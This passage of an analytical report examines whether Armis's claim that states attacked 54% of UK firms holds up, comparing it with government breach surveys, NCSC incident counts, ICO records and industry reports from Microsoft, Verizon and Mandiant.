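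That is much higher than the rate among companies already dealing with an extortion attempt. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that between 19% and 36% of Coveware's clients paid in every quarter from the start of 2024 to mid-2026, with a record low of 19% in the latest quarter. In Sophos's worldwide survey, 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid. Many breaches never lead to a ransom demand, so one would expect the share among all breached companies to be lower than these figures. Repeated attacks give a company more chances to pay, but most of Armis's respondents reported only one or two breaches.

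Armis's American figures have a similar problem. About 300 of the estimated 500 US respondents in 2025 said their company had paid a ransom. Armis put the average payment in the US and Australia at $10.1 million, so one payment per company would total about $3 billion. Armis's 2026 report cites a US Treasury figure of just over $4.5 billion for all ransomware payments reported to the Treasury over the past decade. That figure excludes unreported payments, but it covers the whole country, and a few hundred companies are unlikely to have paid the equivalent of two thirds of it.

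The year-on-year changes are also implausibly large. The share of Australian respondents who said their organisation had never had to pay fell from 44% in the 2025 report to 25% in the 2026 report. If those respondents represent the same group of companies, more than two fifths of those that had never paid a ransom paid one within a year. Coveware's figures show victims becoming less willing to pay over the same period.

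### Explanations other than error

Armis surveyed larger organisations, and attackers ask them for more money. Sophos's worldwide sample includes organisations with as few as 100 employees, and the median victim in Coveware's cases had 750. The median payment was $5.7 million among the 39 organisations with annual revenue above $5 billion that told Sophos what they had paid, and $1.29 million among those with revenue between $1.1 billion and $5 billion. Company size would explain the whole gap only if Armis's typical respondent worked for a very large company, and few organisations with one or two thousand employees have revenue above $5 billion.

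Coveware also warns that its cases are not a representative sample. Some of the largest companies may negotiate through their own lawyers or insurers, and their payments would then be missing from its data.

The period also matters because Armis's question would have included older payments, and Sophos's worldwide median has fallen by 62% in two years. Some respondents may also have counted recovery costs. Armis's researchers say that lost business and data restoration often cost three times the ransom demand. If everyone had included those costs, an answer of £7.71 million would mean a ransom of about £1.9 million ($2.6 million), much closer to Coveware's latest average.

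Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2025* (2025) is the best outside support for Armis's finding. It covers 201 British victims and reports a median payment of $5.2 million, slightly above the estimate from Armis's chart. Sophos collected its answers between January and March 2025, soon after Armis's December 2024 survey. Both surveys questioned IT managers and found that British companies typically paid several million pounds.

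The answers to Sophos's surveys are also unchecked, and they vary a great deal from year to year. The share of British victims who paid fell from 54% in the 2025 report to 18% in the next, while the median demand halved. Sophos's *The State of Ransomware in Australia 2026* (2026) reports that the median Australian payment rose from $186,000 to $855,000 in one year. Some of this variation may reflect real changes in attackers' behaviour, and some may come from the small national samples.

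### How this affects the other answers

A few huge answers cannot distort the 54% figure the way they distort the UK average. One respondent in the £23.7–39.5 million band adds about £100,000 to that average, but no single respondent can move a percentage of 500 people by more than 0.2 points.

The share who said they had paid a ransom is more worrying. A ransom payment should be as easy to remember as a report to the authorities, so if too many people claimed to have paid, too many may also have claimed to have reported cyberwarfare. Respondents may have agreed to both without much thought, a known problem with opt-in panels. Lawyers or senior executives may also have handled either matter without telling the person who answered the survey.

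The ransom answers make it more likely that the 54% is too high than too low, but they do not refute it or show how far off it might be. The question about payments had its own faults, including that it set no time limit and assumed the company makes such payments. A respondent who guessed at a sum could still have known that the company had called the police. Armis has not published data that would show whether the people who reported the largest ransoms were also the ones who said they had reported cyberwarfare.

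## The government's survey of cyber breaches

The British government has run a survey of cyberattacks on businesses since 2015/2016. Unlike Armis, it publishes the full questionnaire and a detailed description of its methods. The results have been official statistics since 2017, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026). In the latest edition, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 43% of UK businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months.

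That number is hardly comparable with Armis's 54%. The official figure for companies nearer the size Armis surveyed is 69%, which covers every kind of attack, including fraudulent emails that nobody opened. Neither official figure measures how many of the attackers worked for a government.

### How Ipsos chooses and questions businesses

The research company Ipsos carried out the interviews between 11 August and 12 December 2025, which included the two weeks of Armis's survey. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes the method in a separate technical report. Ipsos drew a random sample from Market Location, a database of UK businesses, and tried to contact 29,240 of them. Interviewers called each business at least seven times unless it gave an interview, refused or turned out to be ineligible. They asked for the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security.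 The average interview took 24 minutes, and only 4% of businesses answered online.

Ipsos oversampled larger companies because 81% of British businesses with employees have fewer than ten, so a simple random sample would have contained almost no large companies. It interviewed 2,112 businesses, of which 1,154 were micro (1 to 9 employees), 507 small (10 to 49), 296 medium (50 to 249) and 155 large (250 or more). It then weighted the answers so that each size, sector and region counted in proportion to its share of the business population. Large companies make up 7% of the interviews but only 1% of the weighted result, so the 43% mostly reflects very small firms.

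Ipsos completed interviews with only 7% of the businesses it tried to reach, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible contacts. The adjusted rate was 27% in the 2020 edition. A low response rate can bias the results only if the businesses that refuse differ from those that take part, but the department suspects that organisations with serious incidents are less inclined to take part.

Random selection still has an important advantage over an opt-in panel because businesses could not volunteer. People also could not earn money by claiming to have a suitable job, since the only reward was a £10 charity donation that Ipsos offered to large businesses.

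### What counts as a breach or attack

Interviewers read out a list of events and ask whether any happened in the last 12 months, "even if they ended up having no impact on you". The list includes ransomware and other malware, phishing, impersonation of the business or its staff, attempts to take over accounts, and denial-of-service attacks, which are attempts to slow down a website or take it offline. It also includes employees opening confidential files by accident.

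The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also publishes a narrower measure, cyber crime, which leaves out accidents and attacks that security software stopped. Phishing counts as a crime only if someone engaged with the message, for example by opening an attachment, or if the attacker targeted that organisation specifically.

| In the previous 12 months | All businesses | Medium | Large |
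|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% | 65% | 69% |
| Phishing | 38% | 60% | 63% |
| Impersonation | 12% | 38% | 47% |
| Malware other than ransomware | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| Denial of service | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| Ransomware, including failed attempts | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Outsiders gaining access to files or networks | 1% | Not given | 3% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| Any cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 4% | 6% |

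Phishing accounts for most of these results. Among businesses that noticed any breach or attack, 51% had experienced only phishing. Excluding phishing, the share of large companies that fell victim to cyber crime drops from 48% to 6%.

The figures for large companies are imprecise. The margin of error on the 69% is about 8 points, so the true share could plausibly be between 61% and 77%. The 7% for ransomware represents about 11 companies, and the 3% for outside access about five.

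### The trend since 2023

The department changed the wording of its main question for the 2023/2024 edition, so only that edition and the two after it are comparable. The share of businesses that noticed a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% in 2024/2025 and then stayed there. The fall was mainly among small and micro businesses. Ransomware affected 3% of businesses in each of the first two editions and 1% in the latest, while phishing fell from 42% to 38% over the three. The share that fell victim to cyber crime went from 22% to 20% to 19%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

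Among large companies, the most striking change was in cyber crime other than phishing, which affected 16% in 2023/2024, 15% in 2024/2025 and 6% in 2025/2026. The sample included so few large companies that one year's drop is weak evidence of a lasting change. The next edition of the *Cyber security breaches survey*, which Ipsos is carrying out for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media, and Sport, should help show whether the drop lasts. The department concluded that the latest results do "not reveal any broader increasing trend in attacks or cyber crimes".

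Armis's UK figure rose from 47% to 54% between surveys in late 2024 and late 2025, almost exactly the period covered by the last two official editions. The official results do not support the idea that attacks in general became more common over that year, but they do not rule out a rise in state attacks, which may be a small part of the total. If states had broken into 1% of large companies in one year and 3% in the next, the number affected in a sample of 155 would rise from about two to five, and chance alone could easily produce the same change.

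A yes-or-no question also cannot show an increase in attacks on companies that are already constantly attacked. One large business told interviewers that it blocks more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week, and it would still answer "yes" if that number doubled. Ipsos does ask how often attacks happen, and 29% of affected businesses said at least weekly. Those answers did not change significantly from the previous year either, but they would not show an increase from ten attacks a day to a hundred.

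### No question about the attacker

Ipsos does not ask businesses who attacked them. According to the technical report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, earlier questionnaires included questions labelled "source" and "intent", but both were removed before the 2020 edition. Half of businesses say they try to identify the source of an incident, or would if they had one, but Ipsos does not ask what they found. The official statistics on cyber breaches therefore contain no figure for the share of UK firms attacked by states.

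The government also ran a survey of larger organisations until 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) followed the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities from year to year to find out which security practices make incidents less likely or less harmful. The results of its fifth wave came out in February 2026. The department started the survey partly because the Breaches Survey emphasises small firms and offers limited insight into sophisticated attacks on large ones. The longitudinal survey defined a large business as one with at least 250 employees, well below Armis's minimum of 1,000. It left out small firms, so it could not have produced a figure for UK businesses as a whole.

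### Why 43% and 54% are not comparable

Four fifths of the businesses covered by the government's 43% figure have fewer than ten employees, while everyone in Armis's survey worked for an organisation with at least 1,000. Larger organisations receive more attacks and are better equipped to notice them, so this difference in size alone would make Armis's figure higher.

The two surveys also measure different events. A single phishing email is enough for a business to count towards the government's 43%, whereas Armis's 54% covers reports of cyberwarfare to the authorities. Far more businesses receive phishing emails than report cyberwarfare, so this difference should make Armis's figure lower.

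The official question covers 12 months, while Armis's published wording has no time limit, which would again push Armis's figure up. Ipsos also selected businesses at random, whereas Censuswide probably used a panel. Some of these differences raise Armis's figure and others lower it, so the 11-point gap between the two numbers has no useful meaning. It cannot show that state attacks are more common than attacks of all kinds, because the second category includes the first.

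### The closest official figure

The 69% for large businesses is the nearest match to Armis's population, though not a close one. Ipsos asks businesses for their exact number of employees, but the department does not separately analyse those with 1,000 or more. The share among such companies is probably somewhat higher than 69%, because it rises with business size throughout the survey.

In the government's survey, 69% of large companies noticed an attack of any kind in a year. The press version of Armis's finding is that states attacked 54% of UK firms in one year. For both figures to hold, states would have to have targeted most of the large companies that noticed an attack. That is conceivable if one counts every phishing email that might have come from a foreign intelligence service. If a state-sponsored attack means an actual intrusion, the nearest official figures are far lower. In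 the survey, 3% of large companies noticed outsiders gaining access to their files or networks, and 6% experienced any cyber crime other than phishing. The margin of error on the second figure is about 4 points, so the true share is unlikely to be above 10%. Most of those crimes presumably had nothing to do with a government.

The official data on reporting are closer to what Armis asked. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 40% of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to someone outside the organisation. Many of them told only their IT provider. Among the rest, the most common choice was a bank or credit card company (26%), while 9% told Action Fraud, the national service for reporting fraud, 6% told the police, and less than 0.5% told the NCSC, down from 4% a year earlier.

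These percentages give a rough upper limit on the share of businesses that reported to public bodies. The figures for Action Fraud, the police, the government's address for suspicious emails and the other official bodies add up to 36%, assuming no business contacted more than one of them. Multiplying 43% by 40% by 36% gives about 6% of all businesses. The true share is lower because the 40% includes businesses that told only their IT provider.

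Large companies probably report more often than that. Regulators oversee many of them, and 76% of the large businesses in the survey had a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 21% of micro businesses. But for 54% of large companies to have reported an attack to the authorities within a single year, 78% of those that noticed one would have had to report it. Among affected businesses of all sizes, about half that proportion told anyone outside the organisation, and most of the rest said the incident was not significant enough to report.

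This comparison is imperfect because Ipsos asks only about the most disruptive incident, and a company might have reported a different one. Even so, it is hard to believe that more than half of large British companies report cyberwarfare in a typical year. The 54% is more plausible as a total over several years, with a loose definition of cyberwarfare.

### Ransoms and costs

The official results on ransoms also differ sharply from Armis's. In the government's survey, 2% of businesses that noticed a breach or attack said they had paid a ransom, which is less than 1% of all businesses. In Armis's 2025 survey, about half of the UK respondents gave an amount that their company pays. Armis's companies are much larger and its question wasn't limited to a set period, but these differences would need to have a very large effect to explain the gap.

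Medium and large businesses put the cost of their most disruptive incident at a median of £30, and one in 20 gave a figure of £10,000 or more. The department has stopped publishing average costs because a few very large answers can dominate them, the same problem that Florêncio and Herley identified in 2011. Interviewers also read back unusually high or low answers to check them, and researchers listened to the recordings of five doubtful interviews. They changed one organisation's answer to "don't know" and raised another's figures, which a software limit had cut off.

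### What the official survey misses

Respondents can report only what their organisation noticed and what they remember. This matters more for state attacks than for most others, because a company that never notices a spy in its email system will truthfully tell Ipsos that no outsider gained access. The 3% therefore covers only detected intrusions, and the real figure could be much higher.

The answers are not entirely reliable even for ordinary attacks. About three in ten large companies reported no breach or attack in a year, although the question explicitly includes phishing emails that staff ignored. A company with 250 employees is very unlikely to receive no phishing emails in that time. Some respondents probably left out emails that a filter blocked or that seemed too trivial to mention.

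The survey also cannot measure very costly incidents well because, as the department acknowledges, they are too rare and too varied for a sample of its size. Organisations of every size mentioned recent large-scale attacks in the news during the follow-up interviews, but a survey of 155 large companies will usually miss any particular victim. The survey also excludes public bodies other than educational institutions, so government departments do not appear in the business figures.

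The 44 follow-up interviews also covered AI. Most of the organisations did not know of any attacker that had used AI against them, but they assumed that attackers were using it, particularly to write phishing emails. Several worried that these emails would contain fewer of the grammatical mistakes that staff had learned to look for.

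## Incidents recorded by the National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC can examine intrusions directly and draw on GCHQ's intelligence about the attackers, whereas Armis and Ipsos depend on what respondents remember and believe about an attack. Its counts are probably the best official evidence on state-sponsored attacks in Britain, although it publishes few details about them. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 of those as nationally significant.

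### How the NCSC grades an incident

Many cases begin when a victim contacts the NCSC, usually through its online reporting service. Others begin with information from partners or the NCSC's own monitoring. Its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise in the year to August 2026. Staff decide which reports need the NCSC's help, and fewer than one in five did that year.

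The NCSC and law enforcement agencies grade incidents on a six-level scale, which they introduced in 2018.

| Category | Name | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life |
| 2 | Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy |
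| 3 | Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services |
| 4 | Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to local government |
| 5 | Moderate | Serious impact on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or government |
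| 6 | Localised | Impact on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation |

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* explained that "nationally significant" incidents are those in the top three categories. "Highly significant" incidents are those in category 2. Accounts differ on whether a category 2 incident must cause harm. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* describes a serious impact, while Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* describes the potential for one.

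The scale grades incidents by harm and risk, regardless of who the attacker is. A teenager who shuts down a hospital network could cause a category 2 incident, while a foreign spy's reading of a small firm's email might rank near the bottom. Category 3 includes a serious attack on a single large organisation, and most of the employers in Armis's survey would presumably count as large. If a state seriously harmed one of them and the NCSC knew about it, the incident should appear among the nationally significant ones.

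### A record year and then a fall

| Year to 31 August | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The total of 204 serious incidents was a record, and Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) called the review that reported it a "sobering assessment". Highly significant incidents rose from 12 to 18, and there were no national emergencies. But the NCSC handled almost the same number of incidents as the year before, so the increase came from grading more of them as serious. Attacks may have become more damaging, or staff may have applied the scale differently.

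Many of the attackers were probably criminals. Slaughter and May's *Same Warnings. Same Threats. Bigger Consequences* (2025) names Marks and Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover among the year's victims, and in July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on retailers. The 2025 review linked many incidents to "advanced persistent threat" groups. People often use that term for state hackers, but the NCSC's definition also covers highly capable criminal groups, as DIGIT noted, so the review does not give a count of state attacks either.

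The following year's figure was lower than in 2024, even though reports rose by 6%, from 1,727 to 1,831. This is difficult to reconcile with a speech that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave at a conference in Glasgow in April 2026. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported him as saying that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents every week. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’* reported from the same speech that numbers had stayed "fairly steady" since the count of 204.

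The review year had begun the previous September, so four incidents a week would have made at least 120 by then, but the final count for the twelve months was 80. Horne may have been using an average that included part of the previous year. The NCSC may also have regraded incidents later or tightened its criteria. Until it explains the difference, neither the jump to 204 nor the drop to 80 is reliable evidence of how much the threat changed.

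The Record also reported that Horne said hostile governments, rather than criminals, were now behind most of the nationally significant incidents. If that was true of the whole year, at least 41 of the 80 were state attacks.

The record year included the first eight months of 2025, so the NCSC's figures are consistent with a rise in serious attacks of all kinds at around the time Armis's UK figure went from 47% to 54%. The later fall is hard to reconcile with a steady escalation.

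### What Horne counted in June 2026

Horne gave another set of figures in a lecture at RUSI on 17 June 2026. Computer Weekly reported that hostile states had launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months. Other accounts of the lecture contradict both the five-month period and the claim that states were behind all 200 attacks.

*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (Poireault, 2026) gives the period as twelve months, from June 2025 to May 2026. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the host's own account, likewise gives "the year to May 2026". The rate was therefore about 17 incidents a month, less than half of the 40 implied by Computer Weekly's version. The five months in that version may come from misreading "the year to May" as January to May.

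Professional Security, which quoted Horne most closely, reported that the NCSC had "managed" more than 200 incidents affecting organisations in the UK's critical national infrastructure "and supporting ecosystem", and that 75% of them "were believed to be linked to state actors". Critical national infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without, such as energy, water, transport and health. It includes public bodies as well as companies, and the "supporting ecosystem" presumably adds their suppliers.

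That makes about 150 state-linked incidents in a year. "Believed" suggests that some attributions were uncertain, and "linked" might include groups that a government supports loosely. Poireault's paraphrase is equally broad, covering incidents that came from state hackers or had links to hostile states. Reuters (2026) noted in its report on the lecture that China, Russia and Iran have each denied earlier British accusations.

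The 75% figure covers incidents that the NCSC managed, but headlines applied it to all attacks on infrastructure. The two totals are very different because power companies and hospitals receive criminal phishing emails every day and deal with nearly all of them alone. The NCSC's priorities and access to intelligence also mean that its caseload will contain a higher proportion of state attacks than a typical company sees, so applying the 75% to British firms in general would be a mistake.

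Despite the similar totals, the 200 incidents only partly overlap with the 204 nationally significant incidents in the 2025 review. The 204 were serious cases affecting all kinds of victims in the year to August 2025, while the 200 affected infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, apparently at any level of severity. The NCSC rated only 80 incidents as nationally significant in the whole year from September 2025, so many of the 200 must have been less serious unless at least 120 of them happened before September 2025.

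### Comparing the 54% with the NCSC's caseload

If 54% of large British employers had reported a state attack in 2025, between 1,080 and 1,620 organisations would have done so. This range is based on a rough estimate that 2,000 to 3,000 organisations have 1,000 or more employees. The government's business population estimates put the number of private companies with 250 or more employees at roughly 8,000. Only a minority of them have 1,000 or more, but hospital trusts, councils, universities and other public bodies add several hundred employers of that size.

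| | Number in a year |
|---|---|
| Large employers implied by the 54% | 1,080–1,620 |
| Reports to the NCSC, all attackers and sizes of victim (year to August 2026) | 1,831 |
| Incidents needing NCSC support (same year) | 337 |
| Infrastructure incidents believed to be linked to states (year to May 2026) | About 150 |
| Nationally significant incidents, all attackers (year to August 2026) | 80 |

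The implied number is three to five times the number of incidents in which the NCSC gave support, and seven to eleven times Horne's figure for state-linked incidents. Only a large error in the estimated number of large employers would change this. For 54% to equal 337, Britain could have only about 620 organisations with 1,000 or more staff, and every incident would have to involve a different one.

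Reports to the NCSC are numerous enough to contain the figure implied by the Armis survey only if large employers made 59% to 88% of them and all of those employers' reports concerned state-sponsored attacks. Yet hardly any businesses in the government's survey had reported a breach to the NCSC.

If each of the 150 state-linked incidents involving infrastructure had struck a different large employer, states would have attacked 5% to 7.5% of large employers in the year, a more believable share. Some victims were surely smaller, which would lower the share. State attacks on companies outside infrastructure, and any the NCSC did not know about, would raise it.

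Undetected spying cannot explain the gap, however common it may be, because Armis counted only organisations that said they had made a report.

### What could close the gap

Many of the reports may have gone to the Information Commissioner's Office, which companies must generally tell about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The office recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, a quarterly record, according to Martin (2026), in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*. That is about as many reports in three months as the 54% implies for a year, but they came from organisations of every size, including 145 from charities and voluntary groups and 115 from education and childcare.

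These reports are not evidence of state attacks. The regulator sorts incidents by method, and it placed most of the latest ones in a catch-all category for incidents other than phishing, ransomware or other malware. It formally investigated only 18 of the 1,371. A respondent who had filed one of these reports could truthfully tell Censuswide that the company had notified the authorities, and could call the incident cyberwarfare even if no official had looked into who did it.

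Other reports may have gone to the police or to a foreign government. Armis does not say which country's authorities it means, so the British office of an American bank might count a report its head office made to the FBI.

Reports from earlier years could also account for a large part of the difference, because Armis's published wording has no time limit. If one large employer in ten made a report each year, independently of earlier reports, about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷) would have made at least one after seven years. In practice the same companies tend to report repeatedly, so the total would grow more slowly. Even so, a modest annual rate can produce a figure like Armis's without any exceptional year.

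Some reports may concern minor events. A company whose staff forward suspicious emails to the government's reporting address has, in a sense, reported many attacks to the authorities. If its IT manager believes that Russia sends such emails, the manager could answer yes to Armis's question.

Respondents may also have counted ordinary crime, especially ransomware, as cyberwarfare. The Information Commissioner's Office recorded 1,253 ransomware incidents in 2023, 752 in 2024, 620 in 2025 and 321 in the first nine months of 2026. Those reports come from organisations of every size, so ransomware alone could not bring Armis's figure to 54%. Recorded incidents are also falling while Armis's figure rises, although Martin notes that the records may leave out attacks by gangs that steal data without encrypting it.

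Armis also surveyed people rather than organisations, so several of its 500 UK respondents could have worked for the same bank or government department. One report by that employer would then produce several positive answers. The NCSC's count can be too low if it treats an attack on a shared supplier as one incident despite its many victims.

Together these explanations could account for the 54% figure without anyone having lied, but each contradicts part of the press version, in which states attacked more than half of UK firms in a single year. The NCSC's figures are compatible with many large employers having reported something they regarded as cyberwarfare at some point, but are very hard to reconcile with more than a thousand having reported attacks in 2025 that states had actually carried out.

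### Three recent cases of attribution

The NCSC can sometimes say publicly who was responsible for an attack, but often long afterwards and without identifying the British victims. In August 2025, the NCSC and agencies from 12 other countries named three Chinese technology companies that they linked to a worldwide hacking campaign. The hackers had targeted telecommunications, government and transport networks, among others, since at least 2021, so a British telecoms company attacked that year could have waited four years for public confirmation that they worked for China. The NCSC said it had seen a cluster of this activity in the UK but did not name the organisations affected.

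Governments can be more open about an attack on an ally's infrastructure. Britain and the European Union blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. Constantin reported that the NCSC used the attack as a case study in its 2026 review and said 500,000 people could have lost power if it had succeeded.

The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for more than a month from the start of September 2025 and cost the company about £196 million directly. The NCSC said the attack was one reason Britain's economy grew only 0.1% in the third quarter. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility, and in October 2025 investigators were looking into possible Russian links.

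A "Russian link" could mean anything from tools bought from Russian criminals to orders from an intelligence service, so it would not necessarily make this a state-sponsored attack. Constantin's November 2026 article on the NCSC's review names the FSB unit behind the Polish attack, but for this one it gives only the costs and no culprit. The question of Russian involvement seems to have remained publicly unresolved more than a year after the attack.

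Armis's survey began less than three months after production stopped at Jaguar Land Rover. An IT manager there, or at one of its larger suppliers, could have answered in good faith that their company had reported an act of cyberwarfare, and nobody could have shown whether that answer was right or wrong.

The method of entry would seldom have shown whether a state was behind an incident. Constantin reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. State hackers use the same routes. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC found they often got in through internet-facing applications and flaws for which a fix already existed.

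### New reporting rules

Companies outside regulated industries have no general duty to tell the NCSC about an attack. Since 2018, operators of essential services such as energy, water, transport and health have had to notify their regulator within 72 hours of an incident that significantly disrupts the service. An intruder who only watches or copies data may cause no disruption, so this rule misses much of what state hackers do.

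The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend the incident-reporting rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Organisations would have to send a first notification within 24 hours and a full report within 72, with copies to the NCSC. They would also have to report incidents that could have had a significant impact, even if they did not. That could include a state hacker gaining access to a power company's network without yet disrupting it.

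MPs held their first main debate on the bill in January 2026, and most of its duties would take effect only after ministers make further regulations. No report under the new rules could therefore have influenced Armis's survey. The bill would not cover most manufacturers and retailers, including Jaguar Land Rover and Marks and Spencer.

The Home Office proposed separate rules for ransomware and confirmed in July 2025 that it planned to introduce them. The rules would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Other victims would have to tell the government before paying, so that officials could check, for example, whether the money would go to a group under sanctions. Victims would also have to report an attack within 72 hours and send a fuller report within 28 days, though the Home Office had not decided which victims this would cover.

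The ransomware rules would produce a much better record of extortion, particularly of how many companies pay. They would provide little information about state-sponsored attacks, because most ransomware gangs are motivated by money and most state spies never demand a ransom. The sanctions check might reveal some state-backed groups that also extort money, such as North Korean ones.

Reports under the bill would come closer to a count of state attacks, because they would go to an agency that can investigate the attacker. But victims would not be asked to name a culprit, and few could do so within 72 hours. The NCSC would have to return to the reports months later, decide which ones it could attribute and publish a total. Horne's 75% figure suggests that the agency can release such a total without naming victims or exposing its sources.

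## State-backed attacks seen by security companies

Security companies see some attacks that victims never report to the authorities. Some companies rely on telemetry, the data their products collect from customers' systems, and others send investigators to organisations that have found an intruder. Specialists who can compare many cases then judge whether a state was involved.

### Microsoft's ranking of the UK

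Microsoft runs email and cloud services for many large organisations, so it sees more attacks than most companies. Its *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) came out on 1 October. The British trade press reported its finding that the UK was Europe's leading target for nation-state activity, in *UK named Europe’s top target for state-backed cyberattacks* (Garcia, 2026) and *UK faces the most state-sponsored cyberattacks in Europe* (Collins, 2026). The summary line of Collins's article called the number of attacks "unprecedented", but the ranking alone doesn't show this, because a country also moves up when attacks on the others fall.

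Microsoft (2026) compares the year from July 2025 to June 2026 with the year before. More than half of the later year came after Armis's survey.

Microsoft also ranks countries for cyber threats of all kinds, including crime, and the UK does less badly in that ranking. i24NEWS's *Israel is the second most targeted country in the world by cyberattacks* (2026) put Israel behind only the United States. Mukhina's *Ukraine is third in world for cyberattacks after US and Israel* (2026) put Ukraine third in the world and first in Europe, so the UK was no higher than fourth. A year earlier the UK was second, with 5.6% of the world total for January to June 2025, according to Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025).

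That general ranking depends on how often Microsoft's customers are affected, so a country with many customers tends to rank high. The ranking for states is based on "activity", which could mean customers attacked, warnings sent or separate events. If Russian hackers try to get into one ministry fifty times, that could count as one customer or fifty events.

The previous edition gives a rough idea of the numbers. Scroll.media's *Ukraine Ranks Fifth Globally in Number of Cyberattacks* reported that Ukraine led Europe with 277 recorded incidents, and CTech's *Israel ranks third worldwide in cyberattacks, Microsoft says* gave 603 for Israel. These cannot be counts of all attacks, because Ukraine's 2.8% share of the world total would imply about 9,900 incidents worldwide, while Israel's 3.5% share would imply about 17,200. The UK also had twice Ukraine's share, yet Ukraine came first in Europe.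 The incident counts more likely come from a page in Microsoft (2025) headed "Regional sample of nation-state activity levels observed".

If so, Microsoft recorded fewer than 277 state-backed incidents in the UK. The press version of the 54% figure implies that more than a thousand large employers reported a state attack in one year. Microsoft's count is a sample and covers only what Microsoft could see, but both numbers can be right only if it missed most state attacks.

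On this reading, the UK overtook Ukraine between the two editions, but another breakdown already had the UK slightly ahead. teiss' *Microsoft warns of sharp increase in Russian cyber activity targeting NATO* reported that about 20% of Russian state attacks targeted the United States, 12% the UK and 11% Ukraine. It would be odd for Ukraine to trail the UK as a target of Russia and still lead it overall, unless the two sets of figures count different things, so some of the UK's move to first place may come from the choice of measure.

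The order also depends on the attacker. The 2025 edition had separate pages on China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, and the 2026 edition placed Japan third among the targets of Chinese state-backed attacks, according to *AIの自律型サイバー攻撃が実環境へ、日本は中国国家支援型攻撃の標的3位* (三村, 2026).

Many of the targets are not firms. The Russian attacks that teiss described most often targeted government bodies, followed by research institutions, think tanks and charities. InternetUA's *Епіцентр кібервійни* (2026) reported that government's share of all the activity Microsoft recorded, including criminal attacks, rose from 17% to 27% in the 2026 edition. Attacks on ministries and universities, rather than companies, probably account for part of the UK's first place.

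### What investigators find after a break-in

Microsoft also investigates intrusions for customers, and states play a small part in those cases. In its *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), at least 52% of attacks with a known motive involved extortion or ransomware, and 4% were purely espionage.

Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes a larger collection of cases each year. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents and over 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The data come from 2025 (Verizon, 2026). Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone without authorisation actually obtained data, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

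According to *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of the results by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, outsiders carried out 88% of attacks. Organised criminals made up 87% of those outsiders and state-affiliated groups 15%, with some cases counted under both headings. State-affiliated groups were therefore involved in about 13% of all cases (88% × 15%). If the percentages refer to breaches, that is roughly 2,900 of the 22,000.

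Espionage was also the motive in 13% of cases, but these are not necessarily the same cases as the state-sponsored ones. In the previous edition of Verizon's report, 28% of state-sponsored attackers had a financial motive, so counting only espionage would miss some state-sponsored attacks.

Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, investigates intrusions for organisations around the world. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. Mandiant encountered 288 groups of attackers and classed 16% of them, about 46, as espionage groups. Another 41% wanted money, including six North Korean groups that raise it for their government. Counting those six, about 18% of the groups probably worked for states.

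Mandiant could not determine the motives of a further 37% of the groups. If all of them were working for governments, the state-backed share would be 55%, so even a leading investigator with full access to its clients' networks can only estimate that share within a very wide range.

These are also percentages of groups, and the percentages of intrusions could be quite different. One espionage group might have attacked thirty of Mandiant's clients and another only one. Mandiant found that attackers had tried to make money in 30% of its investigations, but the other 70% were not all espionage, since a victim may discover a criminal's intrusion before the criminal tries to make money from it.

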